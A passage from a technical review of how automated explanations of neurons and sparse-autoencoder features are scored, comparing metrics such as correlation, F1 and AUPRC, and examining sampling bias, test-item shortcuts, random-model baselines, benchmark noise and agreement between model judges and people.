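More metrics pass on the bird data because its concepts are common. The researchers kept only attributes present in at least 5% of the images, whereas each ImageNet class covers 0.1%. A metric that works well on balanced data may therefore fail on sparse autoencoder features, which activate far less often.

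The next table gives averages over the eight settings, with an example of where researchers had used each metric.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Linear explanations of image neurons |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | None among the 19 methods |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | None among the 19 methods |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | The 2023 audit |
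| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Network Dissection |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Human ratings of top images |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | EleutherAI's detection test |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | OpenAI's simulation scores |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | Anthropic's simulation scores |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Tests on generated images |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | CoSy |
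| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Networks with built-in concept neurons |

The first five metrics pass, and the study recommends choosing among them. Only correlation and cosine similarity pass in every individual setting. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting the averages.

Top-and-random sampling reduces correlation's result on the extra-labels test from 99.9% to 60.3%, and the two bird settings raise that average. In the other six settings, the score dropped for 45% to 51% of units, about what random changes would produce. A likely reason is that each calculation drew a new sample, which changed the score more than the added labels did.

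On GPT-2, top-and-random correlation is also weak on the missing-labels test, at 69% to 75% compared with 83% to 99% in the vision settings. This may be because individual tokens are rare. The text contains 204,800 tokens, so the top 0.2% of activations covers about 410 of them. If the neuron's token occurs 50 times, at most one in eight of those top inputs can have a label, and a sample of 25 would contain about three labeled inputs at most. Deleting half of so few labels can easily affect the score less than drawing a new sample does. Correlation over all tokens reached 97% and 99% on the same test.

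Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low F1 scores in the 2023 audit to this sampling. Their test supports the mechanism but doesn't reproduce OpenAI's procedure, which scored 640 tokens per neuron. If about 635 of those tokens behaved like random text, and an explanation wrongly covered 0.1% of random tokens, the sample would include at least one wrongly covered token about 47% of the time, compared with 2.5% for 25 random tokens. Both procedures have a sampling bias, but it is smaller in OpenAI's scores than the 60.3% suggests.

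### Where F1 fails

F1 passes on average, but on the missing-labels test for the Places365 output neurons it reached only 56.8%, the same as IoU. AUPRC reached 84.4%. F1's low score is surprising because the study's algebra shows that F1 should always fall when labels are deleted at random, provided at least one input both fits the explanation and activates the unit.

A very strict binarisation threshold could explain this result. The researchers chose each metric's threshold by how well it worked on a small group of validation neurons. Suppose a class has 100 images but the neuron counts as active on only five of them, which gives an F1 of 10 / 105, or 0.095. Deleting half the labels leaves 50 labelled images, and the neuron is active on an average of 2.5 of them. If it is active on two, F1 falls to 0.07, but if it is active on three, F1 rises to 0.11. Most of the study's results use a single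 random deletion per unit, so F1 would fall for only about half of such neurons. Correlation needs no threshold and reached 99.1% in the same setting.

F1 has another weakness when activating inputs are common. Adding random labels raises F1 if

F1 < 2 × (share of unlabelled inputs on which the unit is active)

Suppose a unit is active on 50 of 100 inputs, and its explanation fits 20 of those and nothing else. F1 is 0.57. The unit is active on 30 of the 80 unlabelled inputs, or 0.375 of them, so the condition holds. Adding 20 random labels creates an average of 7.5 true positives and 12.5 false positives, which raises F1 to 0.61 but lowers the correlation from 0.50 to 0.31. The sanity checks rarely detect this problem because they start from explanations that are already good and mostly use rare concepts. The problem matters more in tests where half the items activate the unit.

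### How much the random labels resemble real mistakes

Errors in real explanations are not random. For example, explaining a neuron for one breed of dog as "dog" adds labels to images of other dogs, not buses. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this kind of error using WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. For each ImageNet class, they replaced the random extra labels with the labels of the smallest broader category. For the missing-labels test, they replaced a broad category with its largest subcategory.

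The paper describes the results with real categories as essentially identical to those from the random version. This is true of the metrics that passed (F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC), which all stayed above 91%. But some of the failing metrics did much better with real categories. On the extra-labels test, balanced accuracy rose from 0% to 65% and top-and-random correlation from 47% to 70%. Real categories often more than double the number of labelled images, which probably makes the mistake easier to detect. Both metrics still failed, but the random version may exaggerate how often they miss a real overgeneralisation.

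The researchers also varied how many labels they removed or added, keeping a third or three quarters of them instead of half, or multiplying them by 1.33 or 3 instead of 2. The failing metrics did better when the change was larger, but the overall pattern remained. For one network's output neurons, balanced accuracy's result on the extra-labels test rose from 9% with 1.33 times the labels to 24% with 2 times and 64% with 3 times.

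Passing these tests is necessary for a sound metric but not sufficient, as cosine similarity shows. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird network's concept neurons, cosine similarity's score for identifying the right concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04 on the ranking test described below. The added constant doesn't matter to the network's function, because the next layer can cancel it. Pearson correlation gave the same result with or without the constant, because it subtracts the average, so the researchers recommend it over cosine similarity.

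### Ranking explanations of units with known concepts

A metric can drop whenever labels get worse and still be higher for a wrong explanation than for the right one. To test for this, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concepts they knew, mainly output neurons. They scored every unit against every candidate concept and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 classes, 1,000 of the million pairs are correct.

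They summarised each ranking with the area under its precision-recall curve. An area of 1 means every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one, and random scores give nearly 0. AUPRC is also one of the metrics being tested, which is a separate use of the area.

| Units and labels | Correlation | AUPRC | F1 or IoU | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
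| ImageNet classes, SigLIP labels | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet classes and broader categories | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.437 |
| The same, SigLIP labels | 0.703 | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.491 |
| Places365 classes | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.966 |
| Places365 classes, SigLIP labels | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.792 | 0.533 |
| Birds, concept neurons | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.639 | 0.717 |
| Birds, linear probe | 0.468 | 0.298 | 0.279 | 0.298 |
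| GPT-2 small tokens | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.671 |
| GPT-2 XL tokens | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.770 |
| Average | 0.877 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.661 |

Cosine similarity came second on average, at 0.867. Some metrics that had failed a sanity check came close to F1, including precision at 0.804 and balanced accuracy at 0.798. Spearman correlation over the whole dataset did worst, at 0.085. Nearly all inputs have tiny activations and don't show the concept, and their ranking mostly determines the Spearman correlation.

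The bias of top-and-random sampling towards broad explanations is clearest in the ImageNet rows. With only the 1,000 classes as candidates, top-and-random correlation ranks the pairs almost perfectly, because none of the wrong answers is a broader version of the right one. Adding 400 broader categories, with a unit for each, reduces its result from 0.999 to 0.437. Recall falls further, from 0.999 to 0.083, while correlation over the whole dataset falls only to 0.940.

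The bird results, 0.888 for correlation and 0.639 for F1, fit the researchers' view that thresholding the activations discards information. Discarding label information seems to matter too. AUPRC, like F1, turns activations into zeros and ones, but it keeps graded labels. It beats F1 by 0.04 to 0.08 in the three settings with graded SigLIP labels, and by 0.03 or less almost everywhere else.

AUPRC also beats correlation in all three SigLIP settings. It uses only the order of the labels, so it may be less sensitive to a model's poorly scaled probabilities. Labels for free-text explanations usually come from a model, so the SigLIP results are a better guide than the overall average for many evaluations.

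Correlation's lead may not carry over to hidden neurons. Training pushed most units in this test to output a high probability when their concept is present and a low one otherwise. Hidden neurons have no such target, and they can have many weak activations that a short explanation leaves out. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones and advise against relying too strongly on this ranking. They are more confident in the sanity checks, which gave similar results for both kinds of neuron and agree with the algebra for rare concepts.

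### Reweighting a biased sample

Labelling a whole dataset avoids sampling bias but costs a great deal. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling instead, giving each labelled input in the sample S a weight wᵢ, its chance of selection in a uniform draw divided by its actual chance. They first estimated the mean and standard deviation of the labels:

μ = (1 / |S|) × Σ wᵢcᵢ

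σ² = (1 / (|S| − 1)) × Σ wᵢ(cᵢ − μ)²

After doing the same for the activations, they computed the weighted correlation

r = (1 / |S|) × Σ wᵢ × ((aᵢ − μₐ) / σₐ) × ((cᵢ − μ) / σ)

Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and its explanation fits those 10 and 90 others. The true correlation is 0.31. A rater labels the 10 active images and 100 of the 9,990 inactive ones, and finds one inactive image that fits the explanation. Without weights, the correlation is 0.95. With weights, each inactive image represents 99.9 images, so the false positive counts as about 100 and the correlation is 0.30.

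However, the estimate is unstable. About 40% of samples of this size would contain no false positives, which would make the weighted correlation 1. The researchers therefore tried to find the informative images in advance. In theory, the estimate varies least if the chance of picking an image is proportional to the size of its contribution, which is its standardised activation times its standardised label. The true label is unknown until someone rates the image, so they used SigLIP's guess and added 0.001 to give every image some chance of selection.

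### Combining metrics with opposite weaknesses

Evaluators who test explanations on generated inputs often have incomplete labels, as in the missing-labels test, because they count ordinary inputs that fit the explanation as negatives. They therefore tend to use metrics such as MAD, which incomplete labels hardly affect, but those metrics can't penalise an explanation for being too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest either combining precision measured on generated inputs with recall measured on existing data, as the 2023 audit did, or having a separate model label all the inputs, generated or not.

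The same principle works for other pairs of metrics. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, which fails the missing-labels test, and recall, which fails the extra-labels test. The researchers also took the harmonic mean, 2xy / (x + y), of other metrics x and y. Balanced accuracy combined with its inverse, which treats the labels as the truth and the activations as the prediction, passed both tests. Recall combined with AUC failed the extra-labels test, because each metric fails it alone.

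On ImageNet classes and broader categories, the two forms of balanced accuracy together scored 0.889 on the ranking test with dataset labels and 0.704 with SigLIP labels. F1 scored 0.876 and 0.699. The gains over F1 are small and come from only two settings, and correlation did better than both with dataset labels, at 0.940.

### Human raters and the full range of activations

The crowdsourcing study applied the weighted correlation to explanations from five methods. It covered 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, for a total of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. For each pair, two workers looked at 90 images and selected the ones that contained the concept. The whole study cost $720, while having three workers label all 50,000 images for just one pair would have cost about $600.

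To allow for the workers' error rate of about 13%, Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each concept was to be present. With α positive ratings out of m, an error rate of η and a prior probability π, the estimate is

P = π(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) / [π(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) + (1 − π)η^α(1 − η)^(m−α)]

With a prior of 1%, one positive rating out of one gives a probability of 6%, and two out of two give 31%. A simple vote would give 100% in both cases. The researchers also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior. In their tests, this gave the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings.

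The five methods were single-concept linear explanations, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT (which picks dataset labels by AUC), and two that use language models. Describe-and-Dissect writes descriptions of a neuron's top images, and MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit images to test possible explanations. The table gives average correlations, first with a 1% prior for every image and then with SigLIP's estimates.

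| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, 1% prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one concept | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear explanations ranked first every time. The comparison with a SigLIP prior may favour them, because SigLIP also helped to find those explanations. With the 1% prior, they lead the next-best method by 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02. The human ratings alone therefore support this ranking less firmly than the last column does.

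The methods based on language models did no better than the simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because those methods look only at the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and partly because their quality varies more from neuron to neuron. Both may do better on sparse autoencoder features, which usually have fewer meanings. The workers were not experts, so their ratings could favour simple concepts over ones that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

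The automated SigLIP scores put the five methods in the same order for ViT-B-16 and nearly the same order for ResNet-50, which is useful evidence that automated correlation scoring can compare methods without human raters. The revised version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), describes the correlations as quite low, about 0.2 at best. A correlation of 0.2 means that the presence of the concept accounts for about 4% of the variance in a neuron's activation over ordinary images. Label noise probably lowered the scores somewhat, and each explanation could name only one concept, but a biased sample doesn't explain the low scores.

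### Statistical guarantees

Even a sound metric gives only an estimate when the test uses a sample of inputs, so the best-scoring explanation out of thousands may rank first by chance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses this by treating neuron explanation as machine learning in reverse, where the search is for a concept that matches a fixed model rather than a model that matches a fixed concept. The paper adapts results from learning theory to derive formal guarantees for how faithful an explanation is, then uses them to quantify how stable it is.

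A textbook result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what such a guarantee can look like. If a score is an average of values between 0 and 1 over n random inputs, and the search covers K candidate concepts, then with probability 1 − δ every measured score lies within

√( ln(2K / δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and a δ of 5%, the margin is 0.023. Searching a million concepts instead would widen it only to 0.030.

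The choice of metric still matters. Accuracy is an average of this kind, but for a concept with a base rate of 0.1%, an explanation that fits no input has an accuracy of 0.999. A margin of 0.023 is too wide to distinguish that explanation from a perfect one. F1 and correlation can distinguish them, but this bound doesn't apply to them directly because they are not simple averages. The bound also requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply to unweighted top-and-random scores.

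## Scores reached without reading the explanation, found in 2026

A metric that passes the 2025 sanity checks can still give a misleading score if the test items are flawed. In a multiple-choice exam where the longest answer is always right, a student can get full marks without knowing the subject. A test of explanations has the same problem when the passages that activate the neuron differ from the others in some way unrelated to their meaning. In an October 2026 preprint, Chen measured this problem with explanation-free rules, which answer test items using only clues from how the items were built.

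### Marks on the centre token

Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website with explanations and scores for sparse autoencoder features. In a fuzzing test, a judge decides whether marked tokens fit the explanation. The runs came from a random sample of 500 features in one layer of GPT-2 small, and Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B judged nearly all the runs. A typical run has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones.

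The rule "answer yes if the centre token has a mark" reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Two steps in preparing the passages make this possible:

1. Neuronpedia crops each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation. This puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of them.
2. In activating passages, the scoring program marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, which nearly always includes the centre. In the other passages it picks positions at random, but it restarts the random-number generator from the same seed each time. It therefore keeps marking the same positions, and these almost never include the centre.

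A rule that labels a passage as activating whenever its centre token is marked has a balanced accuracy of (1 + p − q) / 2, where p is the share of activating passages with that mark and q is the share of other passages with it. If p is 0.96 and q is 0, the balanced accuracy is 0.98. If p and q are equal, it is 0.5, no better than guessing.

The number of marks also indicates whether a passage is activating. Non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9. The program gives each non-activating passage as many marks as the activating passages have active tokens on average, rounded up. In activating passages, it marks only the stronger active tokens. A rule that uses only the number of marks reached 0.969.

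The stored runs contain the passages, the activations and the judges' answers, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code and inferred which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess about the seed would change only the positions of the marks in non-activating passages. If those positions were completely random, the centre rule would average 0.880 and beat the judges on 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule based on the number of marks is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on these positions.

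Other versions of the test have different flaws.

| Test items | Explanation-free rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Judges' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
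| EleutherAI's current program | Position 24 has no mark | 0.978 | |
| EleutherAI's current program | Number of marks | 0.944 | |

The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and their peaks can be anywhere, so the centre rule fails, but counting the marks works even better than before. This result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. EleutherAI's current program no longer centres the passages by default, but it always marks position 24 of a 32-token non-activating passage, so a mark there suggests that the passage is non-activating. None of these rules applies to detection tests, because their passages have no marks.

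The judges can't have relied on these cues consistently, or they would have scored much higher. Chen also looked at the few passages (16 per judge) where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The judges accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages without a mark on the centre and rejected all five non-activating passages with one. The judge in Paulo and colleagues' study evidently needed the right explanation too, since it did no better than chance with explanations taken from other features. It is less clear whether the judges used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was also more accurate, but that could be either because they used the count or because those features activate more sharply.

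### Top excerpts in OpenAI's data

A rule that ignores the explanation can also outscore GPT-4's simulator on OpenAI's simulation scoring. The published files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the five random ones. For 400 of these neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 on every token of the first five excerpts and 0 on every token of the rest. The rule's average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, and it scored higher on 287 of the 400 neurons.

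GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule, which Chen chose after looking at the data. But a simulator can get the same kind of credit honestly by recognising which excerpts are about the topic in the explanation, even if it can't tell which tokens activate the neuron. The correlation can be split to show how much of the score comes from each ability:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

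Here r_b is the correlation between the real and simulated excerpt averages, weighted by excerpt length, and r_w is the correlation that remains after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens' activations. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. The first term of the sum is the within-excerpt part and the second is the between-excerpt part.

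For example, if two four-token excerpts have real activations of (0, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), then η² is 1/7 and η is about 0.38.

| Simulated, first excerpt | Simulated, second excerpt | Within-excerpt part | Between-excerpt part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1, 1, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

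The first simulator has information about which excerpt activates the neuron but none about the tokens. The second identifies the right token but predicts the same activity in both excerpts. The third has both kinds of information.

A prediction that never varies within an excerpt can score at most η, which averaged 0.288 over the 400 neurons. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation for all its tokens would therefore score higher on average than GPT-4's simulator, which averaged 0.160. The simulator's score does not prove that it can pick out the right tokens.

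This flaw can't explain most scores of 0.8 or more, such as those of the explanations in the 2023 audit. If a neuron is equally active on a share p of the tokens in its five top excerpts and inactive everywhere else, then η = √(p / (2 − p)). When the neuron is active on only one token in 64, η is 0.09, and it reaches 0.8 only when the neuron is active on about 50 of the 64. A neuron that responds to particular words is active on far fewer tokens than that, so an explanation of it must predict its activity on individual tokens to score 0.8.

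The flaw matters more when researchers compare methods by their average scores. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev simulated the same 400 neurons and averaged 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from the between-excerpt part, and Jev had no lead on rank correlation.

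### Results on natural text

These results show that a high score can be reached without an explanation, but not that published scores rank features in the wrong order. Chen tested for this with 49 features, which Jev simulated on both Neuronpedia's cropped passages and new passages of ordinary web text. If the cropping determined the ranking, Jev's scores on the cropped passages should correlate more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's scores on the ordinary text. Instead, the rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule's scores and 0.73 with the ordinary-text scores, although the uncertainty range for the difference just included zero. Chen had registered this test in advance, and it did not show that cropping harmed the ranking. But the test wasn't very sensitive. On artificial scores, it detected a distorted ranking every time only if the cropping had a weight of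 at least 0.7 in the scores.

The natural passages were 64 tokens long. Each feature normally had five activating passages, with the peak activation at a random position, and five random passages. The table gives average correlations. A shuffled explanation is one that belongs to another feature.

| Prediction | Cropped passages | Natural passages |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the centre token only | 0.720 | 0.003 |
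| Jev, true explanation | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, true explanation | 0.386 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | | 0.019 |

The centre rule beats both simulators on the cropped passages but is useless on the natural ones, where both simulators do far better with the true explanation than with a shuffled one. Most of Jev's score on the natural passages, 0.285 of 0.331, comes from the within-excerpt part, so Jev does use the explanation to find tokens. Its drop from 0.478 on the cropped passages is harder to interpret because the natural passages are also longer and include a larger share of random text.

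A model trained on cropped passages can learn the cue instead of the task. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using the stored passages of 360 features. It scored 0.526 on the passages of 100 other features, but the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. The model trained with explanations scored only 0.193 on natural text.

The work is a single-author preprint, and much of it depends on one autoencoder and on Jev, whose developer has not disclosed its architecture or training data. OpenAI's files have been public since 2023, so Jev's training data may include them. This is less of a concern for the natural-text result, because Chen computed those activations for the study and an open model showed the same pattern at a lower level.

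### Random transformers

An explanation can also fit its feature for reasons that have nothing to do with what the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

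- the normal trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random input vector.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and judged them, mainly by fuzzing. In many settings, particularly with larger models, scores were similar for trained and random versions of the language model, and only the control scored near chance. Paulo and colleagues had earlier found scores near chance for an untrained autoencoder, whereas this study used trained autoencoders on untrained language models. Bricken and colleagues had found that scores separated trained from random models, but they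 used a single-layer model. Heap and colleagues likewise found lower scores for random versions of the smaller Pythia models.

A random transformer still gives each token a consistent input vector, so it can have features that are easy to explain. For example, one feature of an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and the explanation correctly named that word. The control makes the input vectors inconsistent, so its scores drop sharply.

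Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens to distinguish such features from more abstract ones. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token and two bits if it is spread evenly over four. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features had both high entropy and a high score. In random models, entropy stayed lower, and features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores.

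The scores are reasonable here, since "papers" is a good description of a feature that responds to "papers". But a high average is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the language model learned. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones.

### Pipeline settings and benchmark noise

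In the study where they found simulation scores so unreliable across random draws, van der Ben and colleagues also varied the text collection, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. They tested four metrics, including purity. For purity, a judge rates how well ordinary passages fit the explanation, and the score measures whether the best-fitting passages have the highest activations.

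The table gives the reliability of the scores (the share of variation due to lasting differences between features), first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
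| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Some score differences between text collections may be real, since a feature can respond to something that occurs mainly in code. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, where a real difference is less plausible because both are general collections.

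These settings together accounted for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder did, on every metric and in both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The study used one judge model and one layer of each language model, with 100 to 267 features per condition, so the exact shares may differ in other set-ups.

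Average scores moved much less than those of individual features. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four text collections. This helps reconcile the study with *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which found little noise in the explanation score of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The explanation score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single runs must differ by at least 2.78 × √2 × 0.004, or 0.016, for the difference to count as reliable. Errors on individual features largely cancel in an average, so a stable benchmark score doesn't mean that any one feature's score is reliable.

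A benchmark with low noise can still fail to distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points, and scored them at ten stages of training. Only seven of 34 metrics varied enough between the variants to rule out chance, and the explanation score was not one of them. Four of the seven measured how well the autoencoder reproduces its input.

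Two other SAEBench metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, had a worse problem. Both measure the effect of switching off the features most associated with a concept. At some settings, both scores fell as training continued, which would imply that less training makes a better autoencoder. On synthetic data with known features, Chanin also found settings where Spurious Correlation Removal was negatively correlated with true quality. Chanin could not check the explanation score this way because the synthetic features have no meaning in words.

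A benchmark average also weights every feature equally. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that, in autoencoders with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active features account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. They also found that the features that contribute most are systematically less interpretable than the rest. A high average may therefore hide poor explanations of the features users see most often.

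### Model judges compared with people

Most of these scores depend on a language model's judgement, so it matters whether people would agree with it. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues had two people rate the plausibility of proposed functions for 40 features, counting a rating of at least 4 as a pass. The model judge's ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with theirs. The judge agreed with them on 95% and 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (92.5%). A second model judge agreed with the first on 80.4% of these decisions across 250 features.

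*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reported a less favourable result. A language model and three psychologists judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists judged separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The model accepted 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of those the model accepted. The model and the psychologists agreed on 70% of all candidates. Rejecting every candidate without looking would have matched the psychologists on 81%, because they accepted only 19%. Percent agreement can therefore be as misleading as accuracy is for a rare concept. The high pass agreement that Liu and colleagues report is hard to interpret without knowing how many features passed. Their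 rank correlations are better evidence, though they come from only 40 features.

These two studies asked for judgements about whole features. A judge could do well at that and still mislabel individual passages, and detection, fuzzing and simulation depend on labelling individual passages correctly.

### Controls

The studies support five controls, each of which catches a different problem:

- Explanation-free rules show what score the test items allow without an explanation. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside every score, and the within-excerpt part beside every correlation. Researchers should choose the rules in advance, because the best of many rules will look good partly by chance. In fuzzing, giving non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones should remove the cues, although Chen proved this mathematically and didn't build such a test.
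- Shuffled explanations show whether the judge uses the explanation. On OpenAI's neurons, shuffling lowered Jev's score from 0.197 to 0.017, so Jev was using the explanations even though the rule based on the order of the excerpts scored higher. A shuffled explanation can't reveal that the true one is too broad, because an unrelated text will do badly either way.
- Random-model baselines are necessary for claims about what a language model has learned. They matter less if the claim is only that a text describes when a feature is active.
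- Held-out natural text removes the cue from cropping and tests the explanation on new examples. EleutherAI's current program doesn't fully separate the two sets: Chen found that 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had also been shown to the explainer. Activations also need to be computed with the marker that opens a text, as in the autoencoder's training. Without it, Chen's activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 with it.
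- Repeated draws show whether a score would survive a new sample of examples. van der Ben and colleagues suggest a reliability of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the top features of different draws of at least twice what chance would produce. With 250 features, two random top tens share only 0.4 features on average, so the second requirement is a low bar. They call passing both a minimum condition for comparing scores, not a guarantee that the scores measure the right thing.
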